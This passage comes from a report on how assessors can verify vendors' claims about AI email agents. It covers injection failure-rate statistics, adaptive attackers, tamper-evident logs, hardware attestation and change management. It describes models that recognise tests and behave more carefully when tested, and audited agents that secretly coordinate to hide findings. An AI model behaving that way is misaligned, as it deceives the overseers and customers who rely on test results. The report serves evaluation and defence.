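upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials:

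| To bound the failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For claim 5, an assessor who runs 299 injected instructions and sees no failures can support the vendor's figure of 1%. But even a good agent may fail this test. The vendor reported 3 failures in 1,000, and an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has only about a 41% chance of having no failures in 299 trials.

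A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. To bring the bound below 1%, the assessor needs 473 trials with one failure, 628 with two, and 773 with three. The same agent has about an 80% chance of failing no more than three times in 773 trials, while an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

One failure in 299 trials does not refute the claim either, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about three times. The assessor would need at least seven failures to conclude, at the same level of confidence, that the true rate is above 1%. One to six failures would leave the claim unresolved.

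The vendor's claim is about its own stated test set. A bad result on new attacks may show that the developers adjusted the agent to that set, but it doesn't show that the vendor lied about the original result. A customer would probably want to know about the adjustment more than whether the original figure was right.

### Fixing the threshold and the number of trials first

A threshold chosen after the test can always be set to match the result. If the assessor runs 100 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and somebody who wants to approve the agent can decide that 3% is acceptable. Srivastava has the team first choose the maximum failure rate, based on the harm it can tolerate, and then calculate how many trials that requires.

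The assessor also needs to set the number of trials in advance. Suppose the assessor plans to stop at 299 trials if there are no failures, but otherwise to continue to 473 and accept one failure, then to 628 and accept two, and then to 773 and accept three. Each test is valid on its own, but an agent that fails 1% of the time has four chances to pass, and its total chance of passing is about 11% instead of 5%.

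Assessors can look at the data repeatedly during a test if they plan for it and use stricter limits at each look. But they can't keep testing until the agent passes and then report the last result as if they had planned to stop there. This has much the same effect as a vendor submitting the best of five runs, though the assessor may not notice doing it.

### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies to trials drawn at random from the conditions the agent will meet. A spam filter's operator might come reasonably close by sampling last month's mail. But an attacker tries one wording, sees what happens, and changes it, so the attempts are not random draws.

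If 1% of the wordings an attacker might try would get past the model, the agent would fail about 1% of the time in a random test. But an attacker who tries 300 different wordings has about a 95% chance that at least one works. They can then email that wording to every customer, and the failure rate for those emails may be close to 100%.

In Srivastava's framework, the number of attempted attacks depends on the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version and the amount of effort tested. More random trials don't remove this limit. The assessor should therefore report the effort as well as the failure rate: how many people attacked the agent, for how long, what they knew about its defences, and whether they could adapt after each attempt. If the assessor writes "Two experienced testers, who knew the filter's rules, found no successful attack in five days", a customer can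 compare those testers with the attackers it expects.

### Testing a control with it on and off

A low rate of harm doesn't show which control prevented the harm. Suppose an assessor forces 80 harmful messages through the agent and only one reaches an outside mailbox. The approval step may have stopped the other 79, or the customer's mail filter may have stopped most of them, in which case the approval step could be nearly useless.

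An assessor can check whether the approval step reduces harm by repeating the test with the step turned off. In an invented example from Srivastava, harm follows 12 of 40 failures (30%) without a control and 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it, so the control seems to reduce the rate of harm after a failure by about 96%.

These are small samples, so the true rates could be some way from 30% and 1.25%. Srivastava compares the least favourable ends of the two 95% intervals:

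- With the control on, the upper end for 1 in 80 is about 6.8%.
- With the control off, the lower end for 12 in 40 is about 16.6%.
- The conservative ratio is 6.8 / 16.6, or about 0.41.

On this evidence, the control leaves at most 41% of the harm that would otherwise occur, so the assessor can credit it with removing at least 59%. The real effect is probably much larger, but the assessor would need more trials to claim that.

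The trials without the control matter as much as the trials with it. Suppose harm had followed in only 1 of 40 failures with the control off and in none of 80 with it on. Because harm was so rare even without the control, the conservative ratio would be about 70, and the data would be compatible with a control that did nothing.

The assessor can attribute a difference in results to the control only if the tests with and without it are otherwise the same. The assessor should use the same version of the agent and the same kinds of attack, restore the system to the same state before each trial, and mix the two sets of tests in random order. If the assessor instead runs all the tests without the control first, and the model developer updates the model before the rest, the update could explain the difference.

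Switching off a control also creates risk, so the assessor should do it in a test installation with invented customer data and an outside mailbox the assessor owns. If the vendor relies on two controls to back each other up, one test should weaken both at once. Srivastava treats two such controls as possibly correlated until such a test shows otherwise.

### When the test environment differs from production

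A test installation may have stricter settings, less mail and fewer connected services than a customer's. It can also be less restricted. In the isolation failures of 2026, test environments had outside connections that their operators didn't know about.

In Srivastava's refund example, the 60 clean attempts ran through a test gateway, so they support only the claim about the server's check. The broader claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, stays unresolved because none of the evidence comes from production-like conditions.

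An assessor can narrow the gap by comparing the settings of the two installations and then repeating a few harmless tests on the live one. For example, the customer could have the live email agent try to send a marked, meaningless message to a mailbox the assessor controls. These tests would be too few to give a useful bound, but a single message that arrived without approval would show that the live system behaves differently.

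### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave more carefully when something in its input suggests a test, such as invented company names, an empty calendar or a mailbox where every third email contains an attack. This makes the result unreliable even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose a model follows 5% of injected instructions in ordinary use, but recognises nine trials in ten as tests and follows none of the injected instructions in those. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.5%, which gives it about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If it did, the assessor would conclude that its failure rate is below 1%. If it could not recognise tests, it would fail 5% of the trials and almost never pass all 299.

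The assessor can look for this problem by varying how realistic the tests are. One set might put instructions in obviously artificial emails, and another might hide the same instructions in copies of real correspondence, with the customer's permission. If the model fails more often on the realistic set, the artificial results are too optimistic, whatever the reason. An assessor who can read the model's intermediate reasoning can also search it for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

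The model makes no decision in a forced tool call, so the result for the sandbox or the approval software does not depend on whether the model would have recognised the test.

### Samples the vendor chose

If the vendor picks which installations, log entries or attacks the assessor sees, the arithmetic of random sampling no longer applies. Suppose the approval step is off in 20 of the vendor's 200 customer installations. A random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. A sample the vendor picks may have no chance of including one, even if the vendor is honest, because the vendor will naturally offer installations its staff know well and maintain carefully.

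The assessor should draw the sample from a complete list and check it against something else, such as the number of customers the vendor bills. The assessor can also write new attacks and keep them from the vendor until the test is over. Once the vendor has seen the attacks, they are less useful for the next test.

Outsiders who rely on published results face a worse version of the same problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can seldom tell from public information exactly how an evaluation was run, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

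### Faults in the assessor's own setup

An assessor's tools can fail without warning. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe how a company that runs verification software checked its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the software had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the page.

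The same company found 298 pages whose content had changed between two readings. The length had stayed the same in 294 of them, so a tool that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. Both measurements come from one company's system, and the proportions may be very different elsewhere, but the same faults could easily occur in agent testing. For example, a test program that saves only the first part of each transcript would miss a harmful tool call at the end.

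Many assessors also use a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded, because there can be thousands of transcripts to read. If this grader detects only 70% of successful attacks and reports none in 299 trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1.4%, not 1%. The assessor can estimate the grader's detection rate by giving it transcripts of known successful attacks, and can mix in harmless ones to check for false alarms.

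Adding more graders helps less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of graders is worth more than two independent ones. They cite a study in which nine language models from seven families were worth roughly two independent votes. If the agent and the grader use the same model, an instruction that misled the agent may also mislead the grader.

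In a mathematical model of an internal audit that uses a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, the audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Nobody has measured this figure in a real audit, and it depends on assumed values, including that a grader from the same model family shares 90% of its misses with the agent for a common reason. Whatever the true figure, the assessor should, where possible, use a check that involves no language model, such as whether the marked message reached the outside mailbox.

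### A record that allows rechecking

A later reviewer can't recheck "0 failures in 299 trials" from that sentence alone. Srivastava's proposed register links each result to its test and stored traces, and lists the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and control settings. It also includes the test conditions, date, owner and uncertainty. Ghanem and Al-Bander add whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the assessor left out and why. These details would have exposed the partial web pages.

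For a test of an agent, a useful record would also contain:

- the exact text of every attack, the order of the trials and the program that ran them
- the full transcript of each trial, with tool calls, approvals and any messages that arrived
- every trial that crashed or that the assessor stopped early
- the rules for counting a failure, and the name and version of any model that applied them
- the threshold and planned number of trials, with proof of when the assessor set them.

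Crashed trials deserve particular attention because they can hide failures. Suppose 20 of 319 trials crashed and the assessor reports the other 299 as clean. If the agent had started to follow the injected instruction just before each crash, the true failure rate could be about 6%.

The attacks and transcripts may contain customers' data, or instructions that would help an attacker, so the assessor may have to keep them confidential. A second assessor can still examine them under the same restrictions.

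A year later, the developer may have withdrawn the model, making it impossible to rerun the test. A reviewer can still recount the results from the stored transcripts. For example, if the email agent's customer decides that a calendar invitation should have counted as a message, the reviewer can search the 299 transcripts for invitations to outside addresses and correct the result.

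## Can records be made that the assessed party cannot alter unnoticed?

They can, to a large extent. A company can keep its records in a form that lets an outsider detect later changes, and some processors can sign a statement identifying the program that produced a record. Neither method shows that the record was true or complete to begin with.

The hypothetical email vendor claims that its system logs every tool call, and it supplies three months of logs as evidence. If those logs are ordinary files, an engineer could delete an embarrassing entry before the vendor sends them, and the assessor would probably never know.

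### From a single entry to a witnessed log

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), an agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, writes a record of each call. The sample record for an email search contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the inputs and the output.

A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from any piece of data. The common formula SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one letter of an email produces a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. But a hash alone doesn't protect the log, because an engineer who edits an entry can also replace its hash.

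A digital signature adds a pair of keys: a private key for signing the entry and a public key for checking the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. But if the vendor holds the private key, its engineer can edit the entry and sign it again. The records in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* have a similar limit. The runtime protects them with a code made with a secret key, which stops the model from forging a record of a search that never happened, but the company that controls the runtime can still forge one.

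What the vendor can't change is a hash it has already given to somebody else. It could send out the hash of every entry, but a Merkle tree lets it send one hash for the whole log. For a log with eight entries, it works like this:

1. The vendor hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again, which gives two, and then once more. The single hash that remains is the root.

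A change to any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the vendor supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The assessor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other three in the right order, and checks that this produces the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

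A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one. Suppose the log grows from eight entries to twelve. The new root is the hash of the old root joined with the hash covering entries 9 to 12, so the vendor supplies that one extra hash and the assessor repeats the calculation. If any of the first eight entries had been changed or removed, the result would not match the new root.

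The vendor could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the assessor and the other to a customer. An outside witness, an organisation with its own signing key, prevents this. It receives each new root, checks that the root is consistent with the last one it signed, and adds its signature. The assessor accepts only roots with that signature. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces such logs to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The witness receives only hashes, so it never needs to see a customer's email.

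The vendor can alter a record unnoticed until the witness has signed a root that covers it. If the witness signs every hour, an engineer has at most an hour to do this. If the vendor builds the tree from three months of old files the day before the assessment, a valid signature shows only that the files haven't changed since then. The assessor should therefore check the dates of both the first and the latest witnessed roots.

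Permanent records also create a privacy problem, since tool calls may contain personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend tamper-evidence only for the records that the assessor's conclusion depends on. The vendor can also store the emails separately and put only their hashes in the tree. It can then delete an email when the law requires it to, without breaking the log.

### Receipts from the service that receives the call

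None of this helps if a tool call bypasses the logger, because the tree proves only that its entries are unchanged. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the call keeps the record instead. When the agent calls a service, it presents a permission token that contains the public key of the agent's owner. The service writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a witnessed log. The owner later finds the token's receipts and decrypts them.

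A customer of the email agent who held the owner's key could compare the mail provider's receipts with the vendor's log. A receipt for a sent message with no matching log entry would refute the logging claim. The vendor couldn't forge or edit the receipts because it wouldn't have the mail provider's signing key.

Five of the agent's six tools use the customer's mailbox, calendar or customer database, which other companies probably run. The sixth runs scripts on the vendor's own machines, so the vendor itself would sign those receipts.

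Figuera acknowledges that a service can collude with the agent's operator and that an agent that calls no services produces no receipts. The larger obstacle is adoption, because services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Most of the related systems he surveyed sign records on the operator's side, where the operator could forge them. There is also no single, widely used format for agents' audit records, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

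Some model developers already sign part of what their models produce. For example, Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning so that its own service can recognise them when a customer's software sends them back. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this lets the provider check the record's integrity but doesn't let a third party verify where it came from.

An assessor working for one customer has a simpler option that needs no new protocol. The customer can compare the vendor's log with its own mail provider's ordinary activity record. That record has no witness, but the vendor doesn't control it. Signed receipts become more useful when the assessor has to convince people who can't open the customer's account.

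### What a processor measures and signs

A signed log can't show which software wrote it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) gives the example of an operator that swaps the model or disables a safety filter. The log may still be correctly signed, but it no longer describes the system the assessor examined.

A trusted execution environment addresses this. It is a protected area of a processor in which a program can run without interference from the rest of the machine, and it can also produce hardware attestation. The process has four steps:

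1. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code and configuration, known as the measurement.
2. The assessor sends a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and any other data the program wants to include. The signing key stays in the hardware or its firmware, and a certificate from the chip maker or cloud company vouches for the key.
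4. The assessor checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old report. The meaning of a match depends on where the expected value comes from. If the assessor reviewed the source code, built the program from it and computed the hash, a match shows that the reviewed program is running. If the vendor supplied the expected value, a match shows only that the vendor is running the program it said it would run, and it's possible that nobody outside the vendor has examined that program.

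Sokolov tried the procedure on a software emulator of a security chip. A correct, fresh report passed the check. The check detected a change to the value standing in for the model, and it rejected both a replayed report and a forged action record attached to a valid report. This shows that the protocol works as designed, but an emulator can't show how well real hardware resists attack.

Attestation can also protect the tool-call log. The logging program creates its signing key inside the protected area and includes the public key in the attestation. An assessor who finds that key's signature on an entry then knows the attested program wrote it. The vendor never has the private key, so its engineers can't sign a false entry before the witness sees the root.

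### Attestable Audits

The same hardware can protect a test from both the company that owns the model and the assessor that owns the questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, assume that the developer won't reveal its model, the assessor won't reveal its tests, and both must use a computer that belongs to somebody else. An attacker may alter network traffic or control the host machine, take snapshots of its memory and restore earlier states. Their protocol has three stages:

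- **Preparation.** If the model is too large, the protected program compresses it and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions.
- **Audit.** The developer and the assessor check the attestation and load the encrypted model and tests. The program runs the tests and publishes the score, with signed hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
- **Use.** When a customer sends a prompt, the program checks that the loaded model has the audited hash. It returns the answer with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and score.

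This also makes it harder for a vendor to run a test five times and submit only the best result. The assessor has to supply the encrypted tests each time, so it should know how many runs took place. A vendor testing its own agent with its own questions would still have to disclose the number of runs.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three standard test sets. The table shows the main results, with accuracy measured on a general-knowledge test.

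| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, four processor cores, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Unprotected, four processor cores, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Unprotected, graphics processor (GPU), full model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that running a language model on an ordinary processor costs 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU, with neither set-up protected. Protection makes the test about 2.2 times as expensive, mainly because it needs a larger machine, so the protected version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Protection reduces the speed by only a tenth.

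If each of 299 tests produced 1,000 tokens, the protected version would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. A customer deciding whether to buy an agent could accept that. But the prototype can't hold a large model, and its tests were single prompts, not long tasks with tools.

Compression is a more serious limitation. The attestation shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and their accuracy figures differ by 7.5 percentage points. A safety score for the compressed model may therefore not apply to the full one.

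Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. Nobody had measured this when they wrote, but the hardware has since advanced, and *EnclaveX* (2026) attests a processor, a GPU and the application together in about 1.2 seconds.

### Attesting a running agent

A test score describes an agent before it goes to work. Several newer systems also produce evidence while the agent runs.

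In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a public safety filter in a hardware-protected area and load the vendor's private agent behind it. The filter's program handles all the agent's input and output, and can also handle its tool calls. For each answer, the hardware signs a hash that identifies the program and a hash of the prompt and answer. This lets users check that the filter ran while the vendor's prompts stay private.

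The email vendor could run its approval step this way. If messages to outside recipients could be sent only through the attested program, the assessor could review that program's code once and later confirm that the same code handled a particular message.

Jin and colleagues tampered with the filter's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100. The check detected every change. Running the agent in the protected area increased response times by 34% on average. It also needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent. That is 18.5 times as much, but only about $140 a month.

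The proof shows that the filter ran, but the answer could still be unsafe. One of the filters tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so many unsafe answers would still come with valid proofs. Because the filter is public, a dishonest vendor can also practise getting past it. The agent in the experiment used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the hardware measured the program that contacted the model but not the model itself.

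*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that covers more of the agent. Omega runs the model on a protected GPU and the agent's code in a protected virtual machine. A separate program checks every tool call against a written policy, blocks forbidden calls and records the decisions in a tamper-evident log. The attestation covers the model, the agent's code, the policy, the user's input and the result.

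*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools, so including the policy in the attestation matters for the claim about six tools. With Omega, the assessor could check that the attested policy allows exactly six. Omega would not protect the outside services, though, so the mail provider could still mishandle a message after the agent had sent it correctly.

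*ACLE-MCP* (2026) proposes another approach, in which a remote tool accepts an agent's call only after checking an attestation. In its tests, 95% of ordinary requests finished within 15.3 milliseconds, compared with 12.2 milliseconds for a standard login token alone. But the version connected to a real login server and tool did not yet include production attestation or a complete hardware trust chain.

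These prototypes suggest that speed is not the main obstacle. A small vendor usually rents its model, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that most current model services don't offer the necessary hardware. The email vendor could probably attest its tool list, approval step and logger today, but it would still have to rely on the model developer's statement about which model answered.

### Four grades of evidence

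Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could alter it without detection. In the table, "provider" means the company that supplies the agent, and "operator" means whoever runs it. The email vendor is both. Each grade exposes the alterations listed in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Grade | Record | Alteration it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Edits by the agent |
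| 2 | Signed records in a witnessed log | Rewriting by the operator, host or provider after the witness has signed |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested execution | Fabrication by the provider before the witness has signed |

No grade reveals a successful attack on the hardware or its signing keys. The whole assessment gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on, so a vendor can't make up for a doubtful approval log by attesting everything else.

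The email vendor's three months of logs are grade 1. Moving to grade 2 requires ordinary software and a willing witness, and would probably be the most cost-effective improvement for a small company.

The grades don't clearly account for receipts from an outside service. Without attestation, a mail provider's receipt in a witnessed log gets grade 2 at most. Yet the vendor can't fabricate the receipt even before the witness signs, because the mail provider holds the signing key. In this case, an assessor should give more weight to who signed the record than to its grade.

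### Who controls the assessor, and what it shares with the agent

Good evidence is of little use to an assessor who wants to please the vendor, or whose AI tools have the same blind spots as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade two other properties on the same scale:

| Grade | Who controls the assessor | What the assessor's AI tools share with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
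| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the assessed party pays | At most the same cloud |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the tools get their data by a separate route |

If either side won't disclose its components, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1.

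The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the grounds that a vendor seeking an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. An assessor under the vendor's control will approve any result, one that uses the same model as the agent will miss what the agent misses, and altered records can support any conclusion. If the email vendor hires an outside firm (grade 2) that reads the vendor's own logs (grade 1) with the same model as the agent (grade 0), the assessment gets grade 0.

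Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled several audits of a purchasing agent to quantify the grades. In one of them, the internal audit, a human team uses a second agent from the purchasing agent's own model family and finds 5.9% of the faults visible in that audit.

Suppose the purchasing agent misses 100 faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 of these have a cause that also affects the second agent, so the second agent misses them too. It catches nearly all of the other ten. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of the faults the second agent catches, so about six of the 100 are reported.

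Both percentages are assumptions. The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the share of common causes varies between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate varies between 40% and 80%. The model also leaves out anything the human team finds itself, so it describes what a second agent adds, not how well internal audit departments work.

The 5.9% applies to two of the four classes of fault: hidden instructions in a supplier's note, and duplicate invoices with altered payment details. The audit finds nothing when an operator rewrites the log or when the two agents secretly coordinate to hide a finding. That zero doesn't depend on the two assumed percentages, but it does depend on the assumption that such faults never show in logs the provider controls. A real engineer might rewrite a log carelessly and leave traces.

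Other combinations suggest that shared components matter more than who pays. An outside firm that has witnessed records but uses the agent's own model family finds 8.9% of faults in the worst class, while an internal team with different components and attested records finds 51.6%.

However, that comparison optimistically assumes that outside auditors report 90% of the faults they catch even when the assessed company pays them. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid reported only about one violation in eight. AI auditors may be more honest, but if they behaved like those in Gujarat, having somebody else pay them would matter far more than it does in the model.

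Using the lowest grade as the overall grade gives a useful warning, but it can rank assessments badly. The internal team that finds 51.6% has an overall grade of 1 because of its reporting line, while an assessment with grade 2 for all three properties finds 45.8% in its worst class. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want assessors to publish all three grades, and a customer should read them separately.

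### Attacks on the hardware and trust in its maker

Attested records are only as reliable as the hardware that signs them. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that used patterns in encrypted memory, malicious interrupts, and a trick that makes two memory addresses refer to the same place. The signed measurement includes the firmware, so assessors can reject evidence from versions vulnerable to an attack, but only after the attack becomes public.

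Researchers make different assumptions about attackers with physical access to the machine. Bodea and colleagues do not consider physical attacks or side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from signs such as timing). Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers and rely on memory encryption to stop them, but the attacks they cite are a reason to be cautious about relying on that encryption.

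The difference matters especially in assessments. Cloud customers normally use this hardware to protect their programs from the machine's owner, but an assessor needs protection from the vendor. If the vendor owns the machine, its engineers may have months of unsupervised access to it. It is safer if the vendor rents the machine from a cloud company with no stake in the result, because a physical attack would then need that company's help.

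Attestation still requires trust in the company behind the signing key. Sokolov says it moves the question of trust rather than removing it. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon supplied both the machines and the key that signed the results. That's reasonable for assessing a small vendor with no influence over Amazon, but if Amazon were the assessed party, the attestation would itself be self-supplied evidence.

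One remedy is to repeat the audit on hardware from two makers. If the assessor requires matching results, a forger would have to defeat both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that the model and the tests would then be in two places, and a flaw in either could expose them.

### Intact records can be false or partial

Suppose the email agent's log lists Maria, a salesperson, as approving a message at 14:02. An attested program signed the entry, a witness signed the root, and nobody has changed the entry since.

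The attested program's record that Maria approved a message may still be false. A script on the vendor's servers could have pressed the approval button through her account, and the program would have recorded that press accurately. Forging an approval would be much harder if Maria's phone had to sign each one with its own key, though she might still approve messages without reading them.

The log may also cover too little. If calendar invitations don't pass through the approval program, the price list can be sent out in an invitation without appearing in the log, even if every entry is intact and true.

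The verification company Certisyn excluded 82 web addresses from its register because it might have read only part of each page. Even if attested software had produced each reading and a witness had signed its hash, the reading would be evidence only about the part of the page that the software had read.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask for a scope statement with each important record, covering completion, population and exclusions. A record without one can't support a conclusion about anything beyond what was observed, however high its evidence grade. The assessor's report should also state what share of the important records have such a statement.

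For the approval log, the vendor might write: "This log is complete from 1 January to 31 March, except for four hours on 9 February when the logger was down. It covers emails sent for all 200 customers. It excludes calendar invitations, which do not go through approval." A customer who read the last sentence would find the gap in the approval claim without running any tests.

The scope statement is also a self-declaration, and a careless vendor may leave out an exclusion it doesn't know about. The assessor can check the statement by comparing the log with the mail provider's record of every message and invitation the agent sent on 9 February and on several days chosen at random.

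## When does a change to the system invalidate evidence already submitted?

A change invalidates a piece of evidence when it alters something the evidence depended on. If the hypothetical email vendor tests its agent in March and switches it to another model in April, the March report describes a product that customers no longer use, even if the report is genuine, complete and unaltered. The claim it supported may still be true, but the assessor no longer has a good reason to believe it.

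### What can change

The table lists the main parts of the email agent that can change after the vendor submits its evidence, and the claims each change can affect.

| What changes | Example | Claims it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's next model replaces the current one | Injected instructions, and approval if better-written messages persuade more salespeople |
| Prompt | The vendor deletes a warning about instructions in emails | Injected instructions |
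| Tool definition | The vendor adds a file-sharing tool, or lets the calendar tool email guests | Tool list, approval, logging, injected instructions |
| Permission | The agent's account can now send from a shared mailbox | Approval, logging |
| Data source | The agent starts to read attachments | Injected instructions |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes from one conversation to the next | Injected instructions |
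| Monitoring | The vendor logs one call in ten to save money | Logging |
| Hosting | The sandbox moves to another cloud company | Sandbox, logging |

Memory is unusual because it changes with every conversation. An instruction that an attacker injected in March could stay in the agent's notes and take effect in June, even if the vendor has released nothing in between.

Suppliers can also change the agent without the vendor doing anything. The model developer may update the model without changing its name, or the cloud company may alter a default network rule. A director could therefore truthfully sign "we have made no changes since March" even though the agent now follows twice as many injected instructions. The assessor should ask about all changes to the system, including those made by suppliers. A vendor can reduce the problem by using a fixed, dated version of the model, if the developer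 offers one, until the developer retires it.

Customers can make changes too. If an administrator switches off approval for one department, the vendor's evidence about its standard settings doesn't cover that department.

### How quickly evidence ages

If changes relevant to a claim occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a month, the chance that none has occurred after *t* months is e^(−*rt*).

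| Relevant changes | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| One every two months | 61% | 22% | 0.25% |
| Two a month | 14% | 0.25% | Almost zero |

The formula assumes that the average rate stays constant and that one change doesn't make another more or less likely. Both assumptions often fail for real software, because a bad release may need a quick fix and many vendors release on a schedule. If a vendor changes its agent on the first Monday of every month, the chance of no change in five weeks is zero, but the formula gives about 32%. An assessor who knows the release calendar should use it instead of the formula.

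The rates at which separate sources change the system add up. If the vendor makes a relevant change every two months on average, and the model developer and cloud company each make one every four months, the total is one a month. The chance of three months without a relevant change is then 5%.

A claim can still be true after the agent changes, because most changes probably do no harm. Suppose that one relevant change in 20 makes the claim false. At two relevant changes a month, harmful ones arrive at an average rate of 0.1 a month. After three months the agent has almost certainly changed, but a claim that was true at the start has an e^(−0.3), or 74%, chance of having remained true throughout. A customer who ignored the changes would therefore have about a one in four chance of relying on a false claim, but throwing out all evidence after any change would lose a lot of good evidence. The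 one-in-20 figure is invented, and the true share could be very different for changes to a sandbox than for changes to a prompt.

An expiry date alone is a poor solution because few vendors could retest often enough. Suppose a customer wants at least an 80% chance that nothing relevant has changed since the test. If relevant changes occur once every two months on average, the evidence would have to expire after about two weeks. If they occur twice a month, it would have to expire after just over three days. It makes more sense to review the evidence when the system changes. Established certification schemes do this, though they differ on who decides which changes matter.

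### FedRAMP's three types of change

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Providers used to need permission for significant changes to a certified service, but may now notify customers instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the old requirement as one of the largest historical incentives for providers to build separate government versions of their services.

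A 2025 draft from FedRAMP borrowed NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one likely to affect a system's security or privacy substantively. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the current rules, which certified providers must follow from January 2027, subject to grace periods. It divides most significant changes into three types:

- **Routine recurring changes** are regular maintenance, such as ordinary patches. The provider doesn't have to notify anyone.
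- **Adaptive changes** modify the service without introducing significant new security risks. One example is adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services. The provider must notify customers within 10 business days after finishing.
- **Transformative changes** alter the service's risk profile. Examples include a new AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way from existing ones. The provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and its final plans at least 10 business days before, then report again after finishing and after verifying the change.

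The provider decides which type a change is. A notification must explain that decision, include a copy of the impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. Customers get no notification of a routine change, so they have nothing to question. The provider must keep records of how it classified changes, and FedRAMP can ask to see them. FedRAMP recommends an outside review before some transformative changes but doesn't require one.

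If the email vendor sold its agent to a federal agency, some of the changes that matter most could count as routine. FedRAMP gives updating firewall rules as an example of a routine change, and the claim that the sandbox has no internet access depends on such rules. The listed criteria for a routine change don't include whether it weakens a control, although the programme expects providers to manage the risks through mature processes. A new model might count as an adaptive change, and then the agency could use it for two weeks before hearing about it.

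There is still a good argument for notification, because providers that had to wait for permission might leave known weaknesses open for longer, and an unpatched service can be more dangerous than an unreviewed change. FedRAMP can also require a provider under a formal corrective action plan to get approval in advance, so the delay falls mainly on providers with known problems.

### Common Criteria and the impact analysis

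The Common Criteria are an international standard under which laboratories evaluate security products and national authorities certify them. A certificate covers a specific version. One for version 1.0 no longer applies when the product becomes version 1.0.1, according to *What happens when a certified product changes?* from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF).

Developers can extend a certificate to a changed product through a process called assurance continuity. The Common Criteria Development Board's rules, *Assurance Continuity* (2021), require the developer to write an impact analysis that describes every change since the certified version, identifies the evidence each change affects, and gives a conclusion about security. The national authority uses this analysis to decide whether the changes are minor or major.

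If changes to a certified product are minor, the certification authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a report of the changes. If they are major, an independent laboratory has to evaluate the product again, though it can reuse earlier results for parts that haven't changed.

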